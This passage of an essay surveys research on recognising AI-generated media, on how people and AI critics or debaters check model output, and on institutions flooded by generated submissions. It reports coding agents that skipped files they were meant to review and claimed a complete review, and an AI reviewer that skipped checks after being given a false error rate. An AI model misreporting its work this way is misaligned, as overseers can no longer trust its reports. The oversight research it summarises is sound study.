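People don't universally tend to assume that media is fake. Sarfraz and colleagues report a general bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic, but their averages don't support this, because participants called about 46% of the clips AI-generated when half of them were. Participants did notably poorly on real footage of nature, which they judged correctly only 48% of the time. Xue and colleagues found almost no bias in either direction, and Stockner and colleagues found that people judge real faces more accurately than fake ones.

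Elmas compared the Reddit community's collective verdict with the true answer for 285 posts whose submitters knew the origin. The community was right 72% of the time, wrongly flagged 55 real posts and missed 24 generated ones. The odds that it would flag a real post rose by about 16% a month over the year. It also seemed to catch generated posts more often, at nearly the same pace, which suggests growing suspicion rather than a change in skill. Members come looking for fakes, and a submitter who wants to stump them may choose a real picture because it looks odd, so I would not assume that the general public is changing in the same way.

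Even without a general bias, people reject a lot of genuine material as fake. In a study by Tan and colleagues, participants rejected 36% of the real photographs and 51% of the real receipts. A customer who sends a genuine photograph of a receipt could therefore be refused a refund because a reviewer wrongly suspects it is fake. Such doubt can also cause political harm, because someone caught on camera doing wrong can claim that the footage is fake, and this defence works better the more often people doubt real footage.

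### Readers who can tell

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can recognise machine-generated media. The researchers hired readers to judge 30 articles from American publications and 30 that GPT-4o had written under the same headlines. Four readers who never used language models, or did not use them for writing, flagged 56.7% of the generated articles and 52.5% of the human ones as machine-generated, little better than chance. Five who often used the models for writing correctly flagged 92.7% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged only 3.3% of the human ones. Nobody had trained these five or told them which answers were right.

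Experienced and inexperienced readers drew different conclusions from some of the same features. Inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Inexperienced readers also attributed any article with a neutral tone to AI, and they thought that people write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true.

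Experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure, such as the habit of listing exactly three things, in 36%. They also noticed when an article contained no surprises or when everyone it quoted sounded the same. One reader paid attention to names, a useful clue because 63% of the GPT-4o articles included someone named Emily or Sarah.

The five readers then judged another 240 articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some that OpenAI's o1-pro had written with instructions to avoid these signs. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of the full 300 articles. Individual readers were less reliable, and one who had learned to treat slang and contractions as signs of human writing caught 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those written to avoid the signs. The majority vote stayed accurate because the other readers relied on different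 cues.

Five people are too few to say how common this ability is, and the researchers recruited four of them because they resembled a reader who had already done extremely well. All four also did well. It is also unclear how far the skill extends. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), participants beat chance on both faces and voices, but skill at one did not generalise to the other.

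The bigger doubt is whether these results hold for newer models. The articles came from models released in 2024, and some of the signs have faded since. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer long dashes than its predecessors, but that generated stories still differ from human ones in their narrative choices, even after someone edits the style. A program found those differences across thousands of stories, and a person reading a single story may not notice them. Readers who notice dull plots and interchangeable voices may keep their advantage longer than those who depend on lists of suspicious words, which will probably need replacing.

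Expert readers are also a poor way to check large volumes of text. Each earned $2 per article, so a vote of five costs $10, and checking the 186,507 articles in the newspaper audit would have cost almost $1.9 million. Experts may also get tired. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that people judging short news texts became less accurate after about 30 items. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that general-purpose language models can now match specialised detectors, so human experts matter less for screening than they did in 2025.

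### Training

If experience helps this much, lessons might teach the same skill faster. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 test of this idea with 32 American intelligence analysts. An expert spent 30 minutes showing them typical faults in generated pictures, such as malformed hands, waxy skin and impossible shadows. One group judged picture set A before the lesson and set B afterwards, and the other group judged the sets in the opposite order.

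Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, mainly because analysts rejected fewer real pictures, but their own estimates imply a smaller gain. Accuracy rose from 72% to 73% in one group and from 68% to 78% in the other, and the reported 9 points are the difference between these two gains. Because both groups had the lesson, that difference mostly reflects that set A was easier than set B. Averaging the gains of 1 and 10 points cancels out the difference in difficulty and leaves about 5.5 points, with gains of roughly 8 points on generated pictures and 3 on real ones.

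That is still a useful result for a half-hour lesson, and the analysts did not become more suspicious of real pictures. Other lessons have had that side effect. Kamali and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Whether such training improves overall accuracy depends on how common generated faces are. If 1 face in 10 is generated, people would get nearly 2 more generated faces right per 100 faces seen, but 4.5 more real ones wrong.

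Lessons seem to work best when they show people examples. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that neither an explanation of how models make images nor ten practice rounds with feedback helped. For text, *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of three kinds of training, where only training with examples produced a significant improvement. Such lessons need updating, because examples show the faults of particular models. The analysts learned from pictures made in 2024 or earlier, and a lesson about malformed hands is less useful once models draw hands properly.

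### What a flag is worth

A reader who suspects an article needs to know how often such suspicions are right. With prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose that 250 of 1,000 articles are machine-generated, close to the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for web pages. Using the rates from the GPT-4o experiment gives:

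| Reader | Generated articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent user of language models for writing | 232 | 25 | 90% |
| Other reader | 142 | 394 | 26% |

The second reader's flag is almost worthless, because it raises the probability that the article is machine-generated only from 25% to 26%. If a teacher or editor with no experience of these models accused every writer they suspected, they would be wrong about three times out of four.

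The expert's 90% is uncertain because the false positive rate comes from only 30 human-written articles. In the second batch of 60, the same five readers caught 94% of the generated articles but wrongly flagged 10% of the human ones, which would make only 76% of their flags right. If 9% of articles were generated, as in the newspaper audit, the rates from the first batch would make an expert's flag right 74% of the time and the other reader's 10%. An expert's flag may justify a closer look at a text, but I would want much more evidence before accusing its author.

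### Origin and truth

Correctly identifying an item as machine-generated establishes only its origin, so Loth and colleagues asked people to rate both whether a machine wrote each news text and whether it was legitimate news. On average, participants could not tell human from machine text. However, about 98% of the texts were machine-generated, and the roughly 46 judgements of human writing, out of 2,318 in total, are too few to prove that readers cannot tell the two apart.

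Whether a photograph is machine-generated matters more when someone offers it as evidence. If a customer seeking a refund for a cracked phone sends a generated picture of the damage, the picture is not evidence, even if the phone really is cracked. A real photograph of somebody else's cracked phone is not evidence either, and a viewer who correctly identifies it as real may be more inclined to pay the refund.

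Tracing an item to its source may show who made it and, for a picture, when and where it was taken. Elmas found that only 4% of the Reddit comments that gave reasons traced the item's source, while 70% discussed how it looked or sounded.

Checking whether an event happened is sometimes more useful than judging whether an image of it is real. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, somebody posted an AI-generated image showing severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. An expert could have told the company that the image was fake and therefore no evidence of damage, but the earthquake was real, and only an inspection could show whether the bridge was safe.

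## Experiments on whether people can check machine output, alone and with machine help

A reader who knows that a model wrote an article still has to find out whether the article is right. To measure how well people do this, researchers plant errors in machine output or choose tasks that a model usually gets wrong, then count how many errors people catch. Many of these experiments use code because running it can show that it is wrong, while checking a news story may take several phone calls.

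### Why people check too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists studied it in aviation long before generative models existed. In an experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, although the gauges showed the event. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. Some students also followed the aid's advice when the gauges contradicted it. An editor who uses a checking program can make both mistakes, by missing an invented quotation that the program did not flag or by deleting a true sentence that it flagged.

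People check a system's work less after it has done well, because each success makes the next check seem less worthwhile. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One described checking a system's work at first, then stopping after deciding that it did a good job. Another began checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

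Fluency has a similar effect, because people usually take a clear explanation as a sign that the speaker understands the subject. With language models, this is weak evidence. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compared models' explanations with their results on two technical tasks. When the models tried to make programs run faster, their changes worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. When they chose settings for training other models, the gap was 30 points in the other direction. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have used coherence to tell whether to distrust the explanation or the change.

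Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people trusted a language model's answer more when its explanation was longer, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. Longer text also takes more time to check. Suppose an article contains 20 claims, one of them false, and each takes three minutes to check. A reader who has ten minutes and picks claims at random can check three, with a 15% chance that the false one is among them.

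Requiring people to approve each step does not guarantee that they examine it. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people try a system that drafts literature reviews and pauses at certain steps until the user confirms them. Afterwards, 35% reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. They had used the system for only about 15 minutes, and the survey measured their reported trust, not whether they skipped checks.

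### People overseeing a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues also ran an experiment that recorded what reviewers did. They gave 36 people with at least basic skill in Python programming six small tasks each. A coding agent wrote a program for each task, and the participant could read it, run it, change it or question the agent before submitting it. Two programs were correct, two had a defect that an automatic test revealed, and two had a silent defect, which the test missed. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions.

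Participants handed over the defective program in 43 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so these ratings would have been a poor way to find the tasks that needed a second look.

Few of the failures came from doing nothing:

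| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop-off was between checking something and checking a risk that mattered for the task. One program was meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing cancelled charges would necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen at once that the balance was not zero.

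People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better than others at catching silent defects, although people who often used language models for writing were far better than others at recognising generated articles. Skilled Python programmers did catch more defects. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent ones, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Knowing how models write may be enough to identify their work, but people need to know the subject to find the mistakes in it.

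The experiment offers some evidence that success makes people careless. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. However, those 11 tasks came from six people, and overall, participants caught silent defects about equally often before and after a visible failure.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs did. They did not check more often, but they chose better what to check. One said the results had made them think there might be a trap in the questions. Newspaper editors rarely get this kind of feedback on articles they have already approved.

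These miss rates do not carry over directly to other work. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and some participants said they tried less hard because the stakes were low. The study also did not ask anyone to review code written by a human colleague, so it doesn't show that people check a machine's code less carefully than a colleague's.

### How much checking a good record justifies

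Checking less after a long run of good work is not always a bias. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worth the time. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a reviewer who spends *V* minutes on it finds an existing error with probability 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. Repairing an error costs *R* minutes if the reviewer finds it, and an error that gets through costs *c* minutes. The expected total is

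V + q·R·(1 − exp(−V/κ)) + q·c·exp(−V/κ)

The total is lowest when

V = κ · ln(q/q₀), with q₀ = κ/(c − R)

If *q* is below q₀, checking takes more time than it saves. Otherwise, errors get through at the rate q·exp(−V/κ), which equals q₀ whatever the value of *q*. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and dealing with one that got through takes 600, so q₀ is about 0.85%.

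| True error rate | Error rate the reviewer believes | Minutes of checking | Drafts with an error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 | 8.5% |

A reviewer who knows a model's error rate can check less when the model improves, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. Checking less does harm when the reviewer thinks the model is better than it is, and in this example ten times as many errors then get through. An editor could make this mistake by judging a model's error rate on hard articles from its record on easy ones.

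Lijo tested part of this in October 2026 with AI reviewers, not people. One Claude model drafted short briefs with nine financial figures from three companies' filings, and software put a wrong figure into some of them. A second Claude model reviewed the briefs and could look up any figure. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours.

In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) were wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked up figures in every brief and no error got through. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 9 of the 12 faulty briefs (22.5% of all briefs).

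The reviewer calculated correctly from a false error rate of 3%. At that rate, skipping the check would lose an average of 0.03 × 600 = 18 minutes, while checking all nine figures would take 27, so skipping was the better choice. At the true rate, skipping would lose an average of 180 minutes. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure.

A warning did not solve the problem. In another 40 reviews, the instructions again gave the false 3% rate but also said to treat claims about past performance as unverified. In 26 of these reviews, the model called the rate unverified but then checked nothing.

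This experiment used one reviewer model that was given its costs in writing, so it is weak evidence of how a tired editor behaves. But organisations also use models as reviewers, and a false error rate in their instructions could stop them checking without anyone noticing. Lijo's formula also assumes that reviewers adjust their effort gradually, but the AI reviewer checked either everything or nothing 96% of the time in the trials with truthful error rates.

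### When a person and a model decide together

A person working with a model can do worse than either would alone. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly. According to Lijo's summary, 84.5% of the consultants who worked without the model got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who had it. Only 60% were right among consultants who also received an overview of how to write prompts, which apparently didn't teach them when to distrust the model.

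Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better.

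The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues with the same design show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
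| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the person had to know when to overrule the AI. People who are good at the task may also be good at noticing when the AI is wrong, which would explain the bird result. With the hotel reviews, for every 100 answers, people changed about four more from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

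This is evidence against the assumption that adding a human reviewer always improves a strong model's decisions, but it doesn't show that the reviewer should be removed. The comparison uses whichever performer turned out better, and an organisation may not know in advance which one that will be. The average also counts most errors equally, so a reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy on routine items might still be worth keeping if they prevent one very harmful publication.

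Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but newer evidence shows the same pattern. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

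A lack of feedback may explain some of the disappointing results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. AI explanations were associated with human–AI combinations outperforming both people and AI alone when participants learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse results when they didn't. This fits the improvement in the coding study, but the reanalysis compares different experiments, so other differences between them could be responsible.

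### Checkpoints that contained failures

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, June 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. The experiment tested AI agents that chose a research question, analysed a social science dataset and wrote a paper. In 100 runs the agents worked unattended. In another 100, fixed computer code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the final paper. Three experts who did not know which arrangement they were judging found critical failures in 72% of the unattended runs and 16% of the others.

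That comparison changed two things at once, so the researchers ran 80 more trials to separate them, with 20 runs for each combination:

| | With human checkpoints | Without human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for the data | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Model-written code for the data | 45% failed | 70% failed |

In total, 21 of the 40 runs without human checkpoints failed, compared with 13 of the 40 with them. This suggests the people helped, but the difference is small enough that it might be due to chance. Fixed code seems to have helped at least as much.

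The way the researchers counted failures also favours the checkpoints. If the person refused to approve a paper, the run counted as a success, while the unattended agents had no way to stop. Someone who rejected every paper would therefore have a failure rate of zero. Another of the experts' ratings avoids most of this problem. They found no credible method for establishing cause and effect in 69% of the unattended runs and 35% of the supervised ones. At least 19 of those 35 supervised runs did not count as failures, presumably because the person had refused to approve the paper.

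Containing a failure is still valuable because an unpublished paper won't mislead readers. One run compared rural and urban residents to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. This method works only if inflammation was changing similarly in both groups before the scheme began, and a standard test built into the fixed code showed that it was not. The AI reviewers at first played this down, but the person refused to approve the paper.

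The overseers in this study had several advantages over the participants in the coding experiment. The code produced a warning, much like the automatic test that exposed visible defects, so the overseers did not have to think of the right test themselves. At each checkpoint, they judged one particular decision, such as whether the method was sound. They could also refuse, whereas the programmers had to fix the defects they found. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long the overseers spent or whether others would have decided differently, so the experiment cannot show which advantage mattered most.

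### Machine critics

If people fail mainly because they do not know where to look, a machine might help by showing them. Much of assisted oversight, in which people check machine output with the help of other machines, is based on this idea. Assisted oversight is part of a research area called scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes as the problem of aligning models that are smarter than people.

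The simplest assistant is a critic, a model that looks for faults in another model's output:

1. A model writes an answer, a summary or a program.
2. The critic receives the task and the output and lists possible faults, each linked to a particular passage.
3. A person checks each alleged fault and decides whether to accept the output.
4. If developers are still training the critic, they reward it for useful criticism and discourage invented faults.

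The method saves effort in step 3. A participant in the coding experiment might never have thought to test a refund, but if a critic had pointed out that the program ignored refunds, the participant could have confirmed it within a minute.

OpenAI ran two of the best-known early experiments. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary noticed about 50% more flaws than people who did not. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT on programs into which people had inserted bugs. When it was tested on ordinary ChatGPT errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to criticisms written by paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

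The method protects people better from false alarms than from missed faults. People can check a fault that the critic alleges, but when it finds nothing, they have nothing to check. If they take the lack of criticism as a sign that the output is fine, it has the same effect as the aid's silence in the flight simulation.

A critic's instructions also affect how often it objects. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had models judge research proposals and compared their verdicts with experts' verdicts. Under standard instructions, Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, accepted every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. Under more aggressive instructions, it caught 55.6% but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Choosing between these settings requires knowing how common unsound proposals are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

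### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two models should argue while a person judges. An experiment on reading comprehension might work like this:

1. The judge gets a question about a story with two possible answers, but cannot read the story.
2. Two models that can read it each argue for a different answer, and software confirms that their quotations are genuine.
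3. Each model sees the other's argument and responds.
4. The judge picks an answer. If the debate is part of training, the winning model gets a reward.

The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. If a model summarises a 1,000-page report and gets one page wrong, a judge without help might have to read the whole report. An opponent who wants to win can name the page, so the judge has to read only that one. An opponent can also narrow down a branching argument. If every claim rests on ten others, ten levels deep, there are 10 billion claims at the bottom, but if the opponent picks one disputed claim at each level, the judge has to follow only ten.

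Irving and colleagues proved a formal version of this. If the debaters are perfect, a judge who can do only a limited amount of checking could settle a class of problems that computer scientists believe is much larger than the class the judge could settle by checking a single written proof. Real models are not perfect debaters, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, so that an honest opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the faulty step.

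Early experiments with people gave mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that arguments and counterarguments by human writers did not help people answer hard reading questions. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues let people debate at greater length, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges who could not read the stories the questions were about reached 88% accuracy with a debate and 60% with only the questions.

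Much of that last gain could come from the quotations, which gave judges parts of a story they had not read. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate more broadly in 2024, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser throughout, but debate had a clear advantage over no help mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Debate may therefore help an editor who has no time to read a report more than one who has read it but cannot follow the mathematics.

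A 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate between AI advisers helps people judge factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Participants heard either two advisers who disagreed or a single adviser. Debate raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with the single adviser. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic but only about 5 for sceptics, whose prior beliefs were more likely to be wrong.

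### Judging research proposals

Models are still weak critics and judges where nobody can run a test, which is where critics and judges are most needed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from worse ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Groups of four experienced safety researchers scored them separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

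The human judgements needed a lot of filtering. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%. Discussing the proposals and dropping weakly held judgements raised it to 68%. The estimate compares researchers from different pairs, so partners persuading each other cannot fully explain the rise. Keeping only proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five left 92 comparisons, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

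The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points, so its score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure of 77% also needs caution. Baig and colleagues kept only the comparisons on which researchers felt sure, so agreement on ordinary pairs of proposals would be lower. The labels also record experts' preferences, which can be mistaken even when widely shared. Still, a model that cannot predict experts' clearest preferences is not ready to replace them in choosing what to study.

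### Who checks the checker?

If people need a second model to check the first, someone has to check the second, and adding a third only moves the problem. This regress is serious when all the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The share of errors that both miss is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both. With a correlation of 1, 10% do, so the second checker adds nothing. Two copies of the same model that read the same documents are likely to be closer to the last case.

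Machine checkers can also ignore evidence or give a false account of their work. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often such teams catch errors. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or 54% of all runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

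Using checkers with different weaknesses gives a better chance of escaping the regress. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models did better than groups of only people or only models, because people and models tended to make different errors. These groups pooled diagnoses made separately, whereas a doctor who sees the model's answer first may simply adopt it, including any errors.

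Another reply to the regress is that judging is often easier than producing. Almost anyone can check a completed sudoku, including people who could not have solved it. Lijo cites figures that offer some support from GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, in which experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review one. If each further review also took about a quarter as long as the work it checked, all the reviews together would take only about a third longer than the first. But those reviewers were grading finished work, and nobody measured how many errors they missed.

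It is easier to establish that an article should be rejected than that it should be approved, because one confirmed error is enough to reject it, while approving it means ruling out every serious error. Confirming an error that a critic has pointed out is easier than finding it, so critics can help people who could not have found the error themselves. Research proposals may be hard both to reject and to approve. A model can write a plausible proposal in minutes, but experts who had not yet discussed it agreed on its merits only slightly more often than chance.

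Oversight may also fail when the overseer is much less capable than the system it checks. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had language models play games in which one side oversees the other. They then calculated how well oversight would work through a chain of models, each supervising a somewhat stronger one. The total gap was 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. The calculated success rate was about 52% for debate but only 10% for a game in which the overseer had to find a fault deliberately hidden in code. Because these figures come from a mathematical model fitted to the game results, they are better evidence that the type of task matters than of how often real oversight would fail.

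In practice, the chain of checkers can end with a test on planted errors or an audit of a random sample. The result may show that the checker is unnecessary. In one of Lijo's trials, the AI reviewer examined every figure in 20 drafts, found nothing to correct, and made the work 2.2 times as expensive as having a stronger model write the briefs alone. The drafting model had made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, and by the sampling rule given earlier, about 67 clean briefs would have justified skipping the review at those costs. However, planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, and a good result on financial figures is weak evidence about quotations.

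The chain can also end where a person can see the result directly. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows an operator who relied on AI agents to build a software system. Trying out each change before release worked well for behaviour that the operator could observe. The clearest failures occurred in backups, monitoring and automatic recovery, where the operator had only reports from other software. For backups, at least, a person can check without such reports by restoring the files and opening them.

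## Case reports from institutions that received more text than they could read

In most experiments on checking, researchers decide how many items each person sees, but an employer or a magazine has to deal with whatever arrives. The effort of writing used to limit how much people sent and helped recipients judge what they received. Generative models have removed much of that effort.

### Effort as a filter

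People usually submit something only if they expect to gain more than it costs them. If success is worth *v*, a submission costs *c*, and the writer puts the chance of success at *p*, submitting is worthwhile when

p > c/v

Suppose a freelancer would gain $300 from a job and needs an hour, worth $15, to write the application. Applying is worthwhile only if the chance of getting the job is above 1 in 20. If a model cuts the writing time to one minute, the cost falls to 25 cents and the threshold to 1 in 1,200, so it becomes worthwhile to apply for almost every job.

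Recipients could also learn something about the sender from the effort a text required. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* points out that when an excellent letter took hours, only strong candidates who were very interested in the job would write one.

An institution can lose one of these benefits and keep the other. An editor who receives a thousand obviously bad stories has too much to read but can still tell they are bad. An employer who still receives fifty letters, all now equally polished, has no more to read but learns less from them.

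The filter also unfairly kept out capable people who had little spare time or wrote poorly in the recipient's language. Models can help these people get their writing considered.

### Cover letters that stopped being informative

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measured this loss of information using more than 5 million cover letters from Freelancer.com. Employers on this site post short jobs, such as adding a feature to a website, and workers bid for them with a price and a letter. On 19 April 2023, the site released a tool that writes a letter from the job description in one click. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it.

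The researchers measured how closely each letter was tailored to the job by comparing words. They turned every letter and job description into a list of numbers, one for each word, with high numbers for words that the text uses often and few other texts use. If *a* and *b* are the lists for a letter and a job description, the tailoring score is

(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 0 if the two texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. It is crude, since a letter that copied the job description would score very high, but it helped predict whom employers chose before the tool existed.

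After the release, tailoring helped workers much less. Before it, roughly 7% of letters got a callback (a private chat with the employer), and a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another was about 0.5 percentage points more likely to get one. That advantage fell by 52%, to about 0.24 points. Employers relied more on work history instead, and the link between callbacks and the site's reputation score became 22% stronger.

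Workers who kept writing their own letters also benefited less from tailoring them. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT, but employers seem to have discounted tailored letters in general. These figures compare the same market before and after April 2023, so part of the change may have come from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier.

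It is less clear how much the tool helped the people who used it. Access to it raised the callback rate by 0.38 points, or about 5%. But workers with access used the tool for only some of their letters. The published estimates imply that access increased use by about 12 percentage points, so the effect of actually using the tool was

0.38 / 0.118 ≈ 3.2 points

or about 44%. An earlier version of the study put the increase at 51%, which is the figure given by Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*.

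Cui and colleagues call the result only suggestive. It depends on the assumption that callbacks for workers with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend, and small departures from that assumption could erase the effect. The two groups were quite different to begin with, as workers with access had sent about nine times as many applications per active week.

The site did not see a large rise in applications, perhaps because it limits workers to 6 bids a month on the free plan and 100 on the cheapest plan that includes the tool. Such limits can keep the number of applications from growing, but they can't make the letters informative again.

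The share of jobs filled and completed did not change noticeably, and neither did wages. One reason may be that tailoring had given employers little information even before the tool, when differences in it explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks. Employers could also look at reviews of a worker's previous jobs, though someone applying for a first job has none.

Employers can also end up hiring less able workers without any change in the hiring rate. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* describes a companion study of the same site by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, who simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often.

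### A magazine that closed its doors

*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, accepts stories from anyone, charges no submission fee, and pays about 12 cents a word, or about $600 for a 5,000-word story. This made it an obvious target once ChatGPT could write a story in minutes. Its editor, Neil Clarke, thought that many of the people who sent in ChatGPT stories had followed online advice about making easy money.

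On 20 February 2023 Clarke closed submissions. The magazine had received about 700 ordinary stories that month and 500 that he judged to be machine-generated. He found the generated stories very bad and easy to recognise, so they were unlikely to be published. But somebody still had to open and reject them, and their number was growing quickly.

Clarke disliked most of the obvious remedies. A submission fee would keep out writers with little money, and accepting work only from known authors would keep out the new and overseas writers short fiction depends on. He reopened submissions in March with software he had written himself, which works somewhat like a spam filter and sets suspicious stories aside for a closer look.

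The magazine succeeded in reopening to stories from strangers within a month. Clarke has sensibly kept the details of the filter secret so that submitters cannot evade it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how often it wrongly delays a human-written story.

### Wikipedia's rules on generated articles

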